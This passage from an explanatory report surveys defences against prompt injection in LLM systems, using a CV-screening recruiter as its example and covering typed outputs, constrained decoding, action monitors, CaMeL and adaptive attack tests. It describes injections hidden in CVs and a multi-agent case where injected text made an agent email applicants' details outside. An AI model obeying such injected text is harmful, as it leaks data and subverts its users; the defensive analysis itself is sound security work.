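| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 0.002 | 85 | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 0.003 | 100 | 80% |

Coverage is a poor guide to the detection rate here. BERT caught about as many test texts as GPT-2 but had much lower coverage, and Llama caught all 100 with coverage of 80%. The calculation is exact for the fitted cloud, but real texts don't have to follow the cloud's shape. Lowering BERT's threshold to 0.13 raised coverage to 100%, but at least one of the harmful texts used to fit the cloud scored 0.070 and would still have passed.

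A successful certificate would also cover only texts inside the region. The single box for Llama contained only 23% of the harmful texts that were not used to build it. Kezins and colleagues checked only the final step of each classifier, and only for toxic language, so their results don't transfer to commercial filters or to injections in CVs. The method could still help a developer who finds a region that passes and can show that most relevant texts fall inside it.

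### Wording a guarantee

Amer and colleagues recommend that a rule against outputs defined by their meaning or effect should specify a tolerated error rate, under a stated distribution of use and a stated adversary. The same wording suits an input filter. Let D be the inputs expected in ordinary use. A supplier could then make two separate claims:

$$\Pr_{x\sim D}[\text{filter blocks }x\mid x\text{ is harmless}]\le\alpha$$

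$$\Pr[\text{the stated attacker succeeds within }q\text{ attempts}]\le\beta$$

Random sampling can support the claim about harmless inputs. For example, a supplier who wants to promise a false positive rate of at most 0.1%, with 95% confidence, needs to test the filter on about 3,000 randomly chosen harmless CVs and get no false alarms. The promise holds only while new CVs resemble the sample. The claim about attackers is harder to support, because the next attacker may be more skilled than the testers or know something they didn't. A careful supplier reports what particular testers achieved and calls any figure for future attackers an estimate.

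Some common claims need rewording even when there is good evidence behind them.

| Claim | What the evidence can support |
|---|---|
| "Never reveals a password" | Never outputs the exact characters of a listed password |
| "Blocks all prompt injections" | A measured detection rate, for named attacks and a named version |
| "Formally certified" | Blocks every point in a stated region, with the share of relevant texts that fall inside it |
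| "Mathematically impossible to secure" | No exact guard exists for an undecidable policy if the model can output any string |

Amer and colleagues also want suppliers to state what a filter might wrongly exclude and who can correct the mistake. Blocking more isn't always safer, since a filter could withhold a warning that somebody needs. In recruitment, the contract should name a person with the authority to review and restore blocked applications.

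A supplier might properly write: "For CVs like those you received in 2026, we estimate with 95% confidence that version 4.2 flags at most 1% of harmless files. Five testers who could see its verdicts made 100 attempts each, and 12 of the 500 succeeded. The program rejects every file over 20,000 characters." The last claim needs no error rate if the code is correct, because a program can count characters exactly.

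## Moving the check to where a specification exists

The recruiter can't specify which CVs are safe for a model to read, but can let the model read any CV and check the reply. This works if the reply has a format simple enough to specify.

### A CV with 305 possible messages

Suppose the recruiter gives each CV to a model that has no tools, so it can't send emails or open other files. The model may return only two values. One is the applicant's highest qualification, from a list of five options (none stated, diploma, bachelor's, master's, doctorate). The other is years of experience, a whole number from 0 to 60. An ordinary program rejects any other reply and computes the score. If q is the qualification, numbered from 0 to 4, and y is the number of years, the program might use

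$$\text{score}=q+\tfrac12\min(y,12)$$

which gives at most 10 points.

There are 5 × 61 = 305 valid replies, so however a CV is written, the rest of the system can receive only one of 305 messages. With a free-text summary of 100 tokens, from a vocabulary of 50,000, there would be about $10^{470}$ possible messages. The sentence "Approve this candidate for interview" might still influence the model, but it can't reach the program because neither field can hold it.

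An applicant can still cheat. If an injection makes the model return a doctorate and 60 years of experience, the program will accept both values because they are valid. An ordinary lie in the CV would have the same effect. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar defence and excludes false inputs from what it is meant to stop. But a cheat can gain no more than the top score, which an honest applicant with a doctorate and 12 years of experience also gets. Cheating is also easier to find, because a person can compare two values with a shortlisted CV in a minute or so, without working out what each sentence might do to a model.

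The model should read each CV in a separate call, and ordinary code should do the ranking, so that text in one CV can falsify only the values extracted from that CV. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) point out that applicants could use their CVs to discredit rivals as well as promote themselves, for instance by including an instruction to ignore candidates who worked for a particular company.

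Extra fields give the recruiter more information, but they also let the applicant send more distinct messages. Ten yes-or-no questions about skills would raise the number of possible messages from 305 to 312,320. That matters little if only a program reads the answers, but sometimes a second model that can use tools reads them. For this case, Jacob and colleagues allow whole numbers, decimals, true-or-false values and choices from a fixed list. They also keep lists short, because a long list of numbers could encode text. A single number with no upper limit could also encode text.

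Jacob and colleagues built three agents this way. One of them shops online. A model without tools turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10, and the model that chooses the product sees only those scores. No injection succeeded against any of the three agents, but a fake review can still get a score of 10.

A free-text field removes most of this protection. If the recruiter adds "a short summary of the candidate's strengths", the summary can again carry a message from the CV to whoever reads it, including another model. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest a template instead. A model that has seen only the recruiter's request and the job advertisement writes a sentence with blanks, such as "Candidate X has Y more years of experience than the others", and code fills in the blanks from the typed fields. The number of years may still be false, but the sentence can't contain a new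 instruction.

The typed fields also leave out much of what the recruiter wanted from an LLM. Neither field records a judgement such as whether five years of teaching counts towards a training job. The recruiter could add a relevance score from 0 to 10, but the program could check only that the number was in range, so text in the CV could still influence the LLM's judgement.

### Structured outputs

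Developers call replies in a fixed format structured outputs, and can guarantee the format with constrained decoding. Before the software picks each token, a program works out which tokens could still lead to a valid reply and gives all the others a probability of zero. If A is the set of permitted tokens, a token t in A gets the probability

$$\pi'(t\mid f_1,\dots,f_{m-1})=\frac{\pi(t\mid f_1,\dots,f_{m-1})}{\sum_{s\in A}\pi(s\mid f_1,\dots,f_{m-1})}$$

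For example, once the model has written a 6 in the years field, it can add a 0 or end the number, but it can't add a 1.

Constrained decoding also produces a valid reply when the CV is blank or the file is an unrelated photograph, so a valid reply is no evidence that the CV was acceptable. The developer has to provide an option such as "none stated" for missing information. The program should still check the reply, in case the supplier's system doesn't enforce every rule or the reply stops early at a length limit.

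Von Hippel and Miyazono argue that securing structured outputs and tool calls is a language-theoretic problem, because the developer can define a formal language and check the model's text against it. They found that many systems fell short of this in 2025. For example, OpenAI's JSON mode did not guarantee that the output would contain the fields the developer had asked for, so a program that expected a name and an age might carry on with one of them undefined. The code that parses the outputs also usually runs without isolation from the main application, so an attacker who controls the model's output might be able to exploit a bug in the parser.

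A tool call is text that software will execute. If a model writes a database query and the software runs it unchanged, a prompt injection can become an SQL injection. Von Hippel and Miyazono would require the query to conform to a small, safe subset of SQL before it runs, much as Sassaman and colleagues recommended for ordinary applications. Von Hippel and Miyazono also suggest rules such as "this tool never deletes data". A developer who can't enforce such a rule can give the tool a temporary copy of the database instead.

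At one company that routes requests to LLMs, about 21% of requests involved structured outputs and 33% involved tool calls, so these checks would apply to a lot of traffic. Von Hippel and Miyazono also surveyed five startup founders from one investor's network. Four used structured outputs or similar restricted languages, and one had written a custom parser. This sample is too small and narrow to show what is typical, and the researchers call the results anecdotal.

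### Stopping an action

A filter can't always predict from a program's text whether it will delete a file, but a monitor that watches the program run can wait until it tries, and stop it. Amer and colleagues prove that this difference matters. Their monitor sees each action before it happens and either allows it or stops the program. A monitor that makes no mistakes in either direction exists if and only if the set of forbidden sequences of actions is decidable. When the policy is a list H of harmful actions, the rule is very simple. After any permitted sequence s, the monitor decides about the next action a by

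$$\mu(sa)=1\iff a\in H$$

where 1 means stop. The monitor only has to look up the action in the list.

An employer could put "email an address outside the company" and "reject an applicant" on the list. The guarantee then holds whatever a CV leads the model to attempt, as long as the monitor sees every action and can stop it. Amer and colleagues note that research on hidden channels gives reasons to check that assumption in a real system.

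The guarantee doesn't cover the contents of a permitted action. If the rule forbids sending a misleading message, the monitor has to judge the message before it goes out, which is the problem the recruiter started with. Amer and colleagues prove that no exact monitor exists when the violation is delivering a text from an undecidable set. Some harmful programs perform only ordinary operations, such as writing a file, and the harm is in what they write.

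### The privileges of a stranger

David C recommends deciding which actions to allow based on who wrote the text. Under this rule, which came out of a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model processing information from someone should have only that person's privileges. For example, a job applicant can't read other people's applications or send messages from the company's account, so a model reading the applicant's CV shouldn't be able to either.

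Computer security has an older version of this rule. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Biba's 1977 model of data integrity. Under that model, a program that reads less trusted data drops to the data's level of trust and may not then change anything above it.

David C suggests assessing the risk by imagining that the attacker could directly use every tool the model can. If the organisation can't tolerate the risk that remains after limiting the tools, the task may be a poor use of an LLM. He also advises recording failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts and may fail before succeeding.

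### Six ways to arrange a system

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from the same principle. Once a model has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any action with harmful consequences. They describe six designs that achieve this to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Choose a listed action, if the attacker is the user |
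| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the contents of an action |
| Map-reduce | A separate call reads each document and returns a restricted value | Falsify the value for that document |
| Dual LLM | One model plans without seeing the data, and another reads the data without tools | Falsify the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program before the data arrives | Change the values that the program handles |
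| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the query made from the prompt |

The recruiter's typed fields are an example of map-reduce. Planning first suits requests such as "Send today's schedule to my boss". The model commits to reading the calendar and emailing the boss before it opens the calendar, so a malicious entry can't add a recipient, although it can still change what the email says.

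A safe design also has to control the values that go into each action, because fixing the list of tools is not always enough. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may only search for and move files. If the plan leaves open which files to move and where, an injection could make the assistant move private files to a public drive.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, controls both the actions and the values. Suppose a manager asks an assistant to send Julie a summary of the job applicants on Slack, a workplace messaging service. A planning model sees only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program, which in simplified form might be:

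```
applicants = read_database("job_applicants")
summary = reading_model("Summarise these applicants", applicants)
send_slack_message("Julie", summary)
```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line. It fetches the applicants' details, passes them to the reading model, which has no tools, and stores that model's summary in a variable. The planning model never receives the details or the summary, so an instruction hidden in an application can't make the planning model add a line to the program.

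The interpreter also attaches two labels to every value, one recording where the value came from and the other recording who may read it (*CaMeLoT*, 2026). Before each tool call, a rule written in ordinary code checks the tool, the values and their labels, and returns "allow" or "deny". For instance, a rule could block the message if Julie has no right to see applicants' details.

An application can still distort the summary. If the program contains a choice, such as "if the applicant has a doctorate, notify the research team", the application can also affect which branch the program takes. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) therefore describe the guarantee as control-flow integrity, meaning that untrusted data can affect which of the program's existing steps run but can't add new ones.

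The labels are reliable only if the manager's request is trustworthy. If the manager pastes in a paragraph from a stranger's email, CaMeL treats the stranger's words as the manager's. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's developers also found that information can leak indirectly, for example through errors an attacker triggers. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that the interpreter can label a value as trusted even when it depends on an untrusted condition.

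The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues gave the request about Julie to three agents, each running CaMeL. A coordinating agent got the applicants' details from a database agent and asked a messaging agent to send the summary. The messaging agent treated everything in that request as trusted, including text from the database. An injection in that text made it also email the details to an outside address. The researchers ran CaMeL without any rules on data. A rule against outside addresses might have stopped this email. Their fix sends instructions and data between agents separately. Across five models, attacks succeeded in 12.9% of tests without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with the fix.

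### What CaMeL costs

In its developers' tests, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents facing injections, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. According to Narisetty and colleagues, it used nearly three times as many tokens.

The loss was larger in a newer test on industrial maintenance tasks. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. Unlike an ordinary agent, CaMeL can't add a step when it finds something unexpected. In several cases, an agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the program continued without adjusting for the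 change.

Stronger models seem to write better plans, so the drawbacks of using CaMeL may keep shrinking. These models also gain less from CaMeL on fixed tests. Without it, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 injections and Claude Fable 5 resisted 98.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating GPT-5.5's result as proof of immunity, because stronger adaptive attacks succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition.

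Other tests show how much CaMeL's effect on task completion depends on the setting. In *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), attacks succeeded in 2.5% of cases with CaMeL and 17.5% without a defence, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. An agent with PromptArmor, a filter, completed 90%, and attacks on it succeeded in 7.5% of cases. All these figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases, so CaMeL may have stopped only two more attacks than the filter.

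A larger test on small models gives firmer evidence that strict designs stop attacks. *CapLite* (2026) found that CaMeL let through only 20 of 13,935 attacks, but used about 94,000 tokens per task, compared with 28,000 for the undefended agent. The paper's own design, also called CapLite, doesn't rely on a model to write its security rules. It let through no attacks, used 17,000 tokens per task, and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. Three less strict defences completed 6 to 12 percentage points more tasks than CapLite, but let through between 214 and 676 attacks.

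Agents that operate a computer by reading its screen are harder to protect in this way because they often need to see one screen before choosing the next click. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) extends the design to these agents. An added check for misleading screens could not reliably distinguish fake cookie banners from real ones without disrupting ordinary tasks.

### Tests under pressure

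*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* tested nine configurations, from no defence to every defence combined, against an attacker that learned from its failures as it tried to extract three secrets from the model's instructions. Only an exact search of each reply for protected text stopped every leak. The five other single defences eventually let through all or nearly all of the secrets, after 39 to 277 rounds of ten attacks each. Most of them had looked strong after 25 rounds.

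The program that counted the leaks also looked for exact text, so it would have missed a reworded secret. The paper's conclusion that nothing else works is slightly too strong. With the output check removed from the combined defence, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none scored high enough to have included a complete secret. Most of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells security testing. Their simplest advice, to keep passwords out of the prompt and let separate software use them, doesn't depend on the test.

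Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that limit what the agent may do. On a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack adapted to the defence did no better, at 2.6%. But the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45% to about 26%, and the defended agent made about 15 times as many LLM calls. The researchers, whose company builds security tools of this kind, tried only one adapted attack on one weak model, and they say its low success rate may partly reflect a weak attack.

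*AutoDojo*, by Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), adds better evidence. It tested ten defences with an automated attacker that revised its injections after seeing whether they worked. On GPT-4o-mini, five of the defences had kept the success rate of fixed attacks close to zero. The adaptive attacker succeeded more often than the fixed attacks against all of these five except Progent. One filter that had stopped every fixed attack let through 28% of the adaptive ones.

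Rules outside the model don't always help. *INFUSE* (2026) adapted Progent and the central idea of CaMeL to agents that write shell commands, the text commands that control a computer, and measured no security gain from either. Its conclusion covers only those adaptations. One possible reason they didn't help is that a shell command can itself be a program, so checking it requires predicting what it will do.

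### Tasks that need the stranger's text

Ma and colleagues also found that attacks succeeded much more often when the user's request left the choice of action to the text the assistant was reading. A request to pay £200 to a named supplier specifies the action and every detail. "Pay this invoice" specifies the action but leaves the amount and account to the invoice. "Do whatever this email asks" leaves the action to the email too. A rule can't separate the email's legitimate instructions from an attacker's when the user has told the assistant to follow the email.

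Many useful requests are only partly specified. "If this email is a meeting request, add it to my calendar" fits a plan with two branches, and a program can check that the date exists. But a stranger who sends the email still decides whether an entry appears and what it contains. Narisetty and colleagues note that the usual answer is to ask the user to approve the action, which brings back the problem that people approve almost everything. They describe the deepest open problem in the area as the lack of a principled account of which such tasks can be secured.

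Some tasks need more of the text than typed fields can hold. Jacob and colleagues' bug-fixing agent receives a file name, a line number and the type of bug, but a subtle fault may take three paragraphs to explain. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues would let a programming assistant see only a strictly formatted description of other people's code, with method names of at most 30 characters. The assistant then loses the explanations and examples that programmers normally rely on. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of model are unlikely to give reliable guarantees, and they recommend building agents for specific jobs.

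Tests with simple tasks can hide these losses. *AgentDyn* (2026) evaluated CaMeL, Progent and other defences on more open-ended shopping, programming and everyday tasks. According to Ma and colleagues, it showed that simpler benchmarks underestimate both attackers' success and how often defences interfere with legitimate work.

When a model's output is text for a person to read, there may be no harmful action to stop. The CaMeL paper explicitly excludes this case, in which a poisoned document leads to a misleading summary. A hiring manager who asks why a former teacher would make a good trainer needs an answer that depends on the details of the CV, and the CV can distort any answer a model writes from it. The manager could instead use the typed scores to sort the CVs and then read the shortlisted ones.
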